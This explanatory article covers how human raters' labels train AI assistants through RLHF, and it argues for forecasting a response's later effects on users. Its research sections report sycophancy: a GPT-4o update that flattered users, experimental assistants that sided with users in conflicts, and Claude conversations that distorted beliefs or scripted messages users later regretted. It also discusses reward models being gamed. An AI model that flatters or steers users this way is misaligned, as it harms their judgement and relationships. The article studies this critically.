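# Rating AI outputs by their predicted effects on users

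## What raters are asked and how their answers train a model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this stage, the model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to help the user. Developers therefore train it further on human judgement. People called raters, or annotators, read its responses and say which ones are good, and training makes the model produce similar responses more often. Each judgement is called a label.

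For most of these labels, a rater judges quality by scoring a response or picking the better of two. To rate by predicted effects, the same rater instead predicts what the user will feel and do after reading the response, and how other people will treat the user as a result.

The two questions can favour different responses. In an invented example, a user tells an assistant about a quarrel with their sister and asks whether they were right. Response A takes the user's side. Response B is kind but suggests calling the sister. Raters give A an average of 4.3 out of 5 for quality and B 3.9, so training on these scores will push the assistant towards answers like A.

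### From labels to a trained assistant

The standard way to train a model on raters' answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT in three steps, which most later work follows. First, about 40 contractors, who served as the raters, wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate reward model to predict which response a contractor would prefer. Last, the language model answered prompts, the reward model instead of a contractor gave each answer a single number, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers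 more likely.

Raters are asked to compare responses because qualities such as tone or politeness rarely have one correct answer for a rater to write down, and people often find it much easier to compare two candidates, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, without a rater, but they can't check advice about a sister that way.

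The reward model never sees a true score for any response. It has to infer scores from choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The model assigns each response *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

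When the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is one half. Suppose that three raters in four choose A in the sister example. The gap between the rewards that gives a probability of 0.75 is the logarithm of the odds, ln 3, or about 1.1. Training finds this gap by reducing a loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The average loss over the four labels is 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 0.56 at a gap of 1.1. At a gap of 2, which means an 88% chance of A, it rises to 0.63 because the loss on the one B label is now large. Such splits are normal. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

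Only the difference between two rewards is meaningful. Rewards of 1.1 and 0 fit these labels exactly as well as 101.1 and 100, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, advises against reading a raw reward as an absolute amount of value. Better tests of the reward model are how well it predicts choices in pairs it was not trained on, whether its probabilities match how often raters make each choice, and how an assistant trained on it behaves.

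The 0.4 points between 4.3 and 3.9 are a difference in raters' scores, not in reward. Developers mostly treat such scores as secondary, and almost everyone trains on pairwise choices, according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how scores and choices connect. It presents more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company NVIDIA, along with the instructions given to raters. Raters score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, then say which is better and by how much. A difference of up to one point counts as "slightly better". Three to five people judge each pair. The team keeps the three judgements that agree most, averages them and rounds the result, and throws out pairs on which even those three differ widely. The sister pair would probably enter the data as "A slightly better" or, if the raters split, as a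 tie that the reward model never trains on.

A slight preference need not stay slight. When developers train the assistant against the reward model, they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, training looks for the assistant π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

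averaged over prompts, where π_ref is the starting model, *D*_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. For two fixed responses the optimum is easy to work out: training multiplies the odds of A over B by *e* raised to the reward gap divided by τ. Say the starting model gave A and B equally often. With τ at 1, the assistant gives three As for every B, the same split as among the raters. With τ at 0.2 the ratio is 243 to 1. The raters were divided, and the assistant almost always takes the user's side.

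Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A reward model may score ordinary responses fairly accurately but be unreliable for responses that training has selected for their high scores, because this selection also favours anything that raises a score without improving the answer.

### Three kinds of label

Which responses score well depends partly on what raters are asked to judge. A *quality label* is a direct judgement of the response, given as good or bad, a score, or a choice between two responses. A *forecast label* is a prediction of what a user will feel or do after reading the response, or how other people will treat them. An *outcome label* is a record of what actually happened to the user, observed or reported afterwards. Forecast and outcome labels also need a horizon, the time between the response and the effect, which might be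 a minute for relief and a month for a reconciliation.

Labels need not come from hired raters. The user can supply them, and so can a model.

| | The user | An outside rater | A model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality** | Clicks thumbs-up on response A | Scores A above B | Picks A over B |
| **Forecast** | Says whether they expect to call | Predicts whether this user will call | Predicts the call, or plays the user and reacts |
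| **Outcome** | Reports a week later that they called | Finds the call in the user's later messages | Finds the call in the user's later messages |

Users know their own situation best, and only they can report much of what happens to them, but products mostly collect their quick reactions. Lambert shows interfaces that record a choice between two answers side by side, or a single thumbs up or down. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company thought the new signal was one of several changes that may together have caused this, and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

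Outside raters have written instructions and more time, but they are reading about a stranger and never learn whether the stranger made the call. NVIDIA instructed raters to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and one of its examples is a user asking what to do about feeling depressed or suicidal. There are good reasons for caution with such material, but the rule removes many of the cases where a response's later effects matter most.

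Models are cheap to use as raters and can label at any scale. But when a model plays the user and reports that a phone call went well, the report is still only a prediction, because no call has taken place.

Raters give both forecasts and immediate quality labels before the consequences are known, so both are foresight feedback. *RLHS* (2025) reports that immediate feedback often misrepresents the real benefit to users who came for advice. Outcome labels avoid this problem, but most users never report back, and an outcome such as a sister's mood the next week has many causes besides a chatbot's answer.

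### The forecast inside a helpfulness score

Raters already do some forecasting, since it is hard to score response B for helpfulness without some view of whether a call would help. Under the NVIDIA instructions, raters give a 4 to a response "mainly aligned with what the user was looking for". A rater who takes that literally may decide that this user was looking for agreement and score A higher, while another may think ahead to next week and score B higher. Their scores don't record which approach they took.

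Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater with support in mind will lean towards A, and one who wants something the user can act on will lean towards B. Asking them again would not expose the problem, because each rater may be consistently applying a different meaning. The reward model then fits a single scale to ratings that mix these meanings.

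Some instructions already ask raters for an explicit forecast. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to choose between outputs that were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways by deciding which was more likely to harm an end user. Earlier in the project, the same team had asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. This is a real objection to asking for forecasts, but it also applies to helpfulness scores to the extent that raters speculate to produce them, and in those scores the speculation is hidden.

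In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the same raters to judge the quality of advice and to predict its effects explicitly. The raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling and personal training. They read posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline, each with four anonymous replies, and scored every reply on six statements. One of these quality statements, "The response is likely to be effective", was itself a prediction. The raters then ranked the four replies twice, once for the best overall, which the instructions explained as the most effective, and once for longer-term impact. For the longer-term ranking, they had to imagine the person following the advice consistently over the next few months.

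In the first study, 161 raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 equally overall. GPT-4o ranked higher on long-term impact, but the difference could be due to chance. The second study, with 49 raters, used replies that a language model had revised. A revised human reply ranked first overall, while a revised GPT-4o reply ranked first on long-term impact. This is modest evidence, from a small group, that the wording of the question can change which reply ranks first. A reward model trained on either ranking would learn to score that ranking's top reply highest. The study did not follow anyone who took the advice, so it is unknown which ranking was closer to the truth.

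The long-term question also told raters to assume that the person follows the advice, so they did not have to predict whether the user would, which is the hardest part of the forecast. Response B does nothing for a user who will not call. For the sister pair, a forecast question would ask, about A and B separately, how this user will feel just after reading, whether they will contact their sister within a week, and how she will respond if they do.

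A rater might well answer that A leaves the user feeling better tonight and that B makes the user more likely to call their sister. Average scores of 4.3 and 3.9 don't show that difference. The forecast about the call can also be checked, unlike a score of 4.3, because the user either calls or doesn't. It still doesn't settle which response is better. The call may reopen the quarrel, and some people have good reason to keep their distance from a sister, so somebody has to decide how much tonight's relief should count against next week's conversation.

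## Checking whether quality ratings miss later effects

Forecasts take raters' time and are sometimes wrong, so a developer should first check whether a given kind of task needs them. If raters prefer response A to response B, and A also leaves users better off a month later, a forecast would only confirm the quality rating. Forecasts can help when the lower-rated response has the better effect, or when one response is rated clearly higher but the later effects don't differ.

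Several experiments since 2025 have measured ratings and later effects in the same people. They mostly concern personal advice and emotional conversation, where researchers had reason to expect problems, so they can't show how often ratings miss later effects across everything people ask an assistant.

### Taking the user's side in a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments, with 1,604 participants, on what happens when an AI sides with someone in a conflict, much as in the sister example. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added another experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

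In the first experiment, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong each time, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read a supportive reply from the model, and others read a rewritten reply that agreed with the forum. In the added experiment, which used the same disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. In the live experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and unacceptable.

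Participants then rated the quality of the response and how much they had been in the right. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The team averaged these three answers to measure willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how much a sycophantic response changed each rating compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

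| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The sycophantic response would rank first by quality but second by participants' willingness to make amends. Participants also rated a reply 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written it, but this belief made no clear difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

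The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral response, partly because readers often took neutral answers as quiet approval. It is therefore unclear how much the flattery reduced people's willingness to repair and how much the criticism raised it. Less willingness is also not always worse. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had judged the poster to be at fault, but for the live chats the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who was to blame, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

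Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial with a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, each on a personal topic chosen from a list. Compared with users of the other two versions, users of the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and felt better understood.

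Over the same three weeks, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their dealings with real people than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. This is a Cohen's *d* of 0.20, meaning the gap between the averages is a fifth of the standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI's style made no difference. The sycophantic group still preferred friends and family to the AI as a source of advice, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did.

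The two groups reported spending similar amounts of time with other people, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear difference in how well participants felt other people understood them, in their intellectual humility or in their emotional well-being. They had planned the satisfaction measure in advance but classed it as exploratory, so that result needs to be replicated. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical approval could do the most harm there. The effect could well be smaller in a more ordinary mix of conversations.

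### Benefits that fade

A conversation can make someone feel better right away, but the effect may not last. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that talking to a chatbot raised people's momentary well-being more than writing a journal did, but does not establish whether the gain lasts. Two larger trials ran long enough to measure later effects.

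In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 UK adults a chatbot to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were relationship-seeking, meaning they joked, claimed feelings and acted as if invested in the user. Others were cold and formal. The team made these versions by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the internal calculations of the open model Llama-3.1-70B. Changing the vector's strength made the model warmer or colder by degrees.

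After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Relationship-seeking versions also improved mood by about 2.5 points more on average, but their effect on mood weakened over the month. At the end, the two groups did not differ in emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and general well-being. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but very small average effects over four weeks. For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, the estimate was 0.04, and the interval included zero.

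Early ratings of engagement were more misleading than early ratings of helpfulness. A developer who selected for engagement in the first session would have chosen the warm versions, although warmth did nothing for users' health. Selecting for helpfulness would have given no reason to prefer them, because participants rated warm and cold versions about equally helpful, and this hardly changed over the month. But the helpfulness ratings did not reflect that users of the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found no such change in a separate group of people a month after a single conversation.

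In the second trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being. Two to three weeks later, the gap was 0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). A developer who judged the conversations by users' well-being that day would have favoured hobbies, although neither subject had a lasting advantage.

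AI advice may still be useful despite these results. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, and the hobby chatbot gave suggestions too, so no group went without advice. Well-being is also a broad measure for judging one conversation. Someone who gets good advice about a contract may be better off without feeling any different three weeks later.

Luettgau and colleagues also checked which immediate ratings predicted whether participants would report, weeks later, that they had followed the advice. Participants had rated how concrete, safe, valuable and surprising the advice was, and whether they intended to follow it. Intention was the strongest predictor, and surprise had a smaller association. Ratings of value, safety and concreteness did not clearly improve the prediction, although thinking advice valuable may be part of what leads someone to intend to follow it. Participants may also have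 reported following the advice because they wanted to appear consistent with their stated intention.

### What people did and what they reported

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires. Willingness to apologise is a stated intention, and social satisfaction is self-reported. The finding that 76% of the advice group followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group, is also self-reported. People forget what they did or give the answer they think researchers want. The trials include a few direct measures of behaviour, but these only partly match the questionnaires.

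In the imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. Cheng and colleagues analysed these messages and found that 75% of people who had received a disapproving response apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. This supports the questionnaire result with evidence from people's own writing. But apologising to an imaginary person has no real consequences, and the analysis was exploratory.

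The relationship-seeking trial ended with a test in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting, which suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. Yet the relationship-seeking versions as a group did not receive clearly more goodbyes than the cold ones. Moderately warm versions received the most, but the coldest version also received many, and 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt worse afterwards.

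Behaviour can also change without people noticing. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For one group the chatbot had summaries of the earlier conversations, for another it had a profile based on a survey, and for a control group it had no personal information. The groups gave similar answers when asked how personal their conversations had been. But the number of pieces of personal information in participants' messages rose by about 0.25 per session in the group whose chatbot had summaries, compared with 0.16 in the control group. This difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis, but a follow-up survey alone would have missed it.

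Evidence from real use is messier, but it includes actions with consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, by their "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. One example is an assistant writing all of a user's romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

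The team ran the same analysis on conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. According to Anthropic's summary, approval fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the assistant's script or moral verdicts. In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, including one who wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition".

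Forecast labels would need to catch cases where users approve before they act and regret the act afterward. But these conversations were not randomly assigned, and people who click a rating button are not typical users. The tool could detect an act only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and people may be more likely to come back and mention a message that went badly than one that went well.

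Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them were an exception, because they still rated the conversations favourably. They would probably still say they were satisfied if asked a week later. An outcome label for such cases has to record events such as a lost friendship or a cancelled subscription, as well as how the user feels about them.

The bias can also enter training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more disempowerment potential.

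None of these studies included reports from the users' friends, partners or relatives, so the evidence on how other people treated the users comes almost entirely from the users themselves.

### Where quality ratings may be enough

A forecast adds least when the rater can see the result immediately. If a user wants a script that renames files, a rater can run it to see whether it works, which is most of what the user cares about. The rater can also look up a unit conversion or a train time. Asking how the user will feel in a month would mainly add guesswork. But the rater has to do the checking. *RLHS* found a gap between immediate ratings and real benefit in shopping advice, much of which concerns plain facts about products.

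Anthropic's figures fit this division. The rate of disempowerment potential was about 9.5% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5.6% in those about health, but under 1% for science and technology and close to zero for software development. The software figure is weaker evidence because the team first filtered out purely technical conversations, assuming disempowerment hardly applied to them. The rates also cover only one kind of effect. They don't measure, for example, whether a student who receives working code learns to write it.

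Even within personal advice, many differences between assistants seem to have no later effect to predict. In the personalisation trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that neither memory nor a survey profile changed how useful participants found the chatbot, how close they felt to it or how much they regretted sharing information, so ratings and effects agreed. The usefulness ratings did miss one effect. People whose chatbot had the survey profile ended the week more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group did, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

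Harmful advice was also rare in the advice trial. Luettgau and colleagues used an automatic checker to block risky messages before participants saw them, and a later manual review judged 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. Participants were members of the general public with mostly low-stakes problems, and each had one conversation. People in a crisis, or those who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, could fare differently.

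Small effects are harder to dismiss for an assistant than for a single adviser. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a slight drop in social satisfaction could matter across hundreds of millions of users. Such effects are therefore worth measuring properly, but how much they matter also depends on whether they grow, level off or disappear after three weeks, which nobody has yet tested.

### A trial with a few hundred users

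A developer can test its own product by following up with the users who received a few hundred rated responses and seeing whether their answers change the ranking. Suppose the developer finds 400 users who ask for advice on a family quarrel and agree to a follow-up. It randomly assigns half to a version of the assistant that tends to take the user's side, and half to a version that gently raises the relative's point of view. Raters score the responses in the usual way. A week later, the developer asks each user whether they have contacted the relative, how it went and whether they regret anything they did.

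Random assignment is needed because users differ in ways that affect their outcomes. In the advice trial, people who said they had followed the advice gained more well-being than those who had not, but the same was true among people who had only discussed hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change are more likely to follow suggestions and would feel better anyway. A developer who only compared ratings with outcomes in existing records could mistake such a difference between users for an effect of the response.

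Say raters give the first version an average of 4.3 and the second 3.9, as in the sister example. A week later, 30% of the first group and 42% of the second have contacted their relative. The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 21, so the second version ranks higher on contact. The answers about regret and how the contact went help show whether more contact was good.

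A few hundred users are enough to detect an effect of this size but not a much smaller one. With 200 people in each group, a trial would detect a difference the size of the one in social satisfaction (Cohen's *d* of 0.20) only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 400 people per group. If the ranking appears not to change, the developer should check the confidence interval before deciding that quality ratings are enough. A narrow interval around zero supports that decision, but if the interval is wide, the developer needs to follow up more people.

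Users who don't reply can also skew the comparison. The advice trial kept about 95% of its participants, but they had signed up for a study, and an ordinary product will keep a much smaller share. If the users whose call went badly stop answering, the version that prompted more calls will look better than it is. Paying users to reply helps, and so does comparing response rates between the groups. If users consent, evaluators can also check their reports against their later messages.

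How long a trial should follow users depends on the task. One week is long enough when the outcome is a phone call. But if the relationship-seeking trial had stopped after a day, it would have found an 11-point lead in engagement and missed the later decline in that lead. To test a companion chatbot, a developer would have to assign each user to one version for several weeks, because some effects appear only with repeated use. The developer should be willing to release both versions, since the people in the trial will act on what they read.

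The result applies only to the kind of task tested. If the ranking reverses for family quarrels, the developer has a reason to collect forecasts for them, but career advice needs a separate trial.

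## Writing the forecast question

Once a trial shows that quality ratings favour the wrong answers about family quarrels, the developer needs a forecast question for raters. "How will this response affect the user?" is too vague. One rater will predict the user's mood tonight, another a phone call next week, and a third the reply from the user's sister. They will seem to disagree, although each may be right. A usable question specifies whose reaction to predict, which effect, over what period, compared with what, and how to record the answer.

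Researchers have faced these choices before, mostly for other purposes. *Misinfo Reaction Frames* (Gabriel, Hallinan and colleagues, 2021) asked crowd workers how readers would react to news headlines, to study misinformation. *COBRA Frames* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presented a dataset that explains why a remark offends in one situation and not in another, partly to help content moderators. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, October 2026) introduced STOU, a benchmark that tests whether AI assistants in devices such as smart glasses understand how a request could do harm.

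| | Gabriel and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | News headline | Remark, with speaker, listener and situation | First-person video with a harmful request |
| Fields for effects | What readers would feel; what they would do; likelihood of reading or sharing (1–5) | Emotional reaction; cognitive reaction | Affected party; mechanism; consequence |
| Other fields | Writer's intent; real news or misinformation | Speaker's intent; target group; power difference; implied meaning; type of offence | Action the user intends |
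| Size | 25,164 headlines | 32,582 remarks in context | 2,902 requests |
| Who wrote the predictions | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 |

Only the headline dataset used predictions collected from people. Gabriel and colleagues chose 80 workers who had good records on earlier tasks and could tell real headlines from misinformation at least 70% of the time. Pairs of workers agreed on that distinction 79% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These figures don't measure how well the workers agreed about readers' feelings.

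Models wrote nearly all of COBRA's main dataset. GPT-3 had produced the remarks for an earlier dataset, and GPT-3.5 added the situations and reactions, following a few examples the researchers had prepared. Three people each checked 500 of the situations and the explanations for 567 remarks, under 2% of the total. At least two of the three judged 97% of the explanations likely. But accepting a prediction is easier than making one, especially when the prediction is broad. For example, all three accepted "hurt, invalidated, angry, or ashamed" as a woman's reaction to being told she was a waste of oxygen.

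For STOU, GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers from the video, the request and two human-verified labels, one for who could be harmed and one for the type of harm. None of the three datasets records what a reader, listener or user did afterwards, so all their labels are forecasts.

### Whose reaction

Raters find their own reaction easiest to report, but they are not in the user's situation, such as having quarrelled with a sister. Gabriel and colleagues asked about both perspectives in one form. Workers reported how "readers" would typically react to a headline, and then how likely "you" would be to share it or read more. On average, they rated their own likelihood at about 2.0 out of 5 for headlines they took for misinformation and 3.2 for those they believed. Because the team had selected workers for their ability to spot misinformation, these ratings probably understate how far a false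 headline would spread among less careful readers.

Asking about a typical user gives every rater the same person to imagine, which makes their answers comparable. But that person may resemble few real users. In *Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people reported their own emotions about the same 3,111 events, and people with similar personalities agreed with one another more than with everyone else.

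A forecast for a typical user can also miss danger to a vulnerable one. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to rate the safety of AI advice on health and money by the likelihood and severity of harm. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 ("safe") for a generic user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the model also read a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone in debt, ill and isolated. The team did not formally validate the scores against human ratings, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

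Raters can agree about a generic user and all overlook the user at risk, so agreement between them will not expose this problem. A developer can check for it by having raters repeat a sample of forecasts with a user profile attached.

A forecast about the specific user in the conversation is the easiest to check later, because the developer can ask that user what happened, but the rater needs some description of the person. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters read a description of a programmer and chose between two coding answers for that person, with instructions to ignore correctness. If the description contains facts that are missing from the conversation, a reward model that reads only the conversation can't learn how those facts affected the label. Either the reward model should receive the description too, or the rater should work from the conversation alone.

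The rater has even less to go on when predicting effects on a third party. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) studies "vicarious annotation", in which raters say how they think other people would label an item. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) asks raters what supporters of another political party would find offensive, and reports that it is hard to train a model to predict these labels. Those raters could at least draw on what they knew of the other party, while a rater here knows the sister only from the complaint of someone who is angry with her.

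Raters should be asked about the user and the third party in separate questions, since a general question about who might suffer can miss the user. Han and colleagues found that every model they tested recognised harm to the user least often. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, recognised the danger in 92% of requests that endangered someone visible in the video but in only 65% of those that endangered the user. They suggest that models may treat a risk to oneself as a personal choice. Human raters could well do the same when a user decides to cut off a sister.

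### Which effect

A response can change how users feel, what they believe, what they do and how other people treat them. It can improve some of these and worsen others, as in the sister example, so each effect needs its own question.

A forecast question can avoid confusing feelings with actions by asking only about acts that someone else could confirm, such as a call or a message. Gabriel and colleagues gave workers separate boxes for feelings and actions, but workers put some answers in the wrong box. The team reclassified single emotion words in the action box as feelings, and feelings that contained the word "want" as actions. Wanting to call a sister would therefore count as an action even if the call never happened.

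Workers also left some boxes empty, and the team filled these with reactions drawn at random from short lists that suited the headline's other labels. For a headline that looked false and unlikely to spread, the lists included "feel lied to" and "fact-check this article". A model trained on the data learns from these reactions as if someone had predicted them for that headline. In any dataset of this kind, stock phrases that recur unusually often may be a sign that blank answers were filled in this way.

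COBRA's "cognitive reaction" covers the lesson a person draws from a remark, what they do next, and the long-term harm of hearing such remarks repeatedly. Two raters could therefore both give good answers that have nothing in common. For example, one might predict an action, such as the person avoiding a teacher, and the other a belief, such as the person feeling that they have to work harder.

STOU instead breaks an effect into a chain of three links: the affected party, the mechanism and the consequence. For response B, one chain could be that the user calls, the quarrel starts again and the two stop speaking. A model earns one point for the right party, two for the mechanism and two for the consequence, and needs three points to pass the harm test. Han and colleagues chose this threshold because it best matched human verdicts on a sample of 225 answers. A model can still pass if it names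 the wrong victim, or if it gets the victim and mechanism right but the consequence wrong. A developer who collects such labels should keep the three scores as well as the total, to see which link raters get wrong.

How other people respond depends on what the user does first. If a rater gives a 40% chance that the user calls their sister and a 60% chance that she responds warmly if they do, the chance of a warm conversation is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. A single question about whether the two will make up would not show which step the rater doubts. The developer can check the 60% only against users who called, whose sisters may have been friendlier to begin with.

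### How soon

Reactions within minutes are easier to predict because little else can affect them, but responses that bring quick relief already tend to get higher quality ratings. After a year, the response would be one of many influences on how the user and the sister get along. For the call to the sister, the forecast can use the same one-week horizon as the follow-up trial.

Zhou and colleagues separated short-term emotional reactions from longer-term cognitive ones but didn't set dates for either. Their longer-term field also combines the effect of one remark with the effect of many. An assistant's developer has to choose which of these to forecast, because an effect that builds up over a dozen conversations, like the drop in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, may be too small to predict for any single response.

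When a request could cause several kinds of harm, STOU asks for the one expected soonest. This makes answers easier to compare, and it suits a device that guides people's next step in a manual task. In personal advice, the same rule would select the awkwardness of a phone call over the estrangement that might follow from never calling. Han and colleagues soften the rule by also accepting up to three other plausible harms as correct.

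If the question gives no time horizon, raters will supply their own. Most people contact a sister eventually, so one rater might answer 95% and another 20% while expecting the same behaviour. Raters may also overlook a stated horizon. To test for this, the developer can ask half the raters about the next day and the other half about the next month. Every call within a day is also a call within a month, so the average for the month should be clearly higher. If the two averages are about the same, the raters are probably ignoring the horizon.

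### Compared with what

Raters often see two responses side by side, while a user usually reads only one. *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) showed that comparing options side by side can distort predicted feelings. In one study, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems and rated how happy they would be on a nine-point scale. Students who saw all the sales figures together gave average ratings of 3.3 for 80 copies and 8.5 for 240. Students who saw only one figure gave average ratings of 7.1 for 80 copies and 7.9 for 240, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the figures together did not exaggerate the difference between selling no copies and selling 80, which Hsee and Zhang regard as a difference in kind rather than amount.

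*Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* (Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 people. It reproduced the poetry result, but not the result of the second experiment, in which people copied out positive or negative words. The bias is therefore better established for imagined situations than for real experiences, and neither experiment asked people to predict a stranger's feelings. Still, a rater who sees both responses to the sister question may overestimate how much better response A will make the user feel. Seeing both should do less to distort a forecast of whether the user will call, because calling or not calling is closer to a difference in kind than in degree.

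Showing each rater only one response prevents side-by-side comparison from inflating the gap between two responses' predicted effects, but it requires more raters. Some raters are more optimistic than others, so each response needs several, assigned at random, for their differences to average out. The developer can first run a small trial in which some raters see one response and others see both. If the gap is much wider among raters who see both, comparison is probably inflating it.

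Comparing each response with no response at all also helps. Some users would call their sister anyway, so a forecast of 45% after response B is not enough to tell how much B increased the chance of a call.

### Words, categories or probabilities

Raters who answer in their own words can describe effects that the form's designer never thought of, but their answers are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to write COBRA's explanations and measured how closely its wording matched the reference text. The model scored 55 out of 100 for the speaker's intent, 23 for the emotional reaction and 19 for the cognitive reaction. The measure counts shared words, so a correct reaction that is worded differently from the reference can score as low as a wrong one.

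Categories are quicker to fill in and compare, and they suit feelings better than actions. The training part of the headline dataset has 2,609 distinct feelings and 15,036 distinct actions, so a short list of categories would leave out far more actions.

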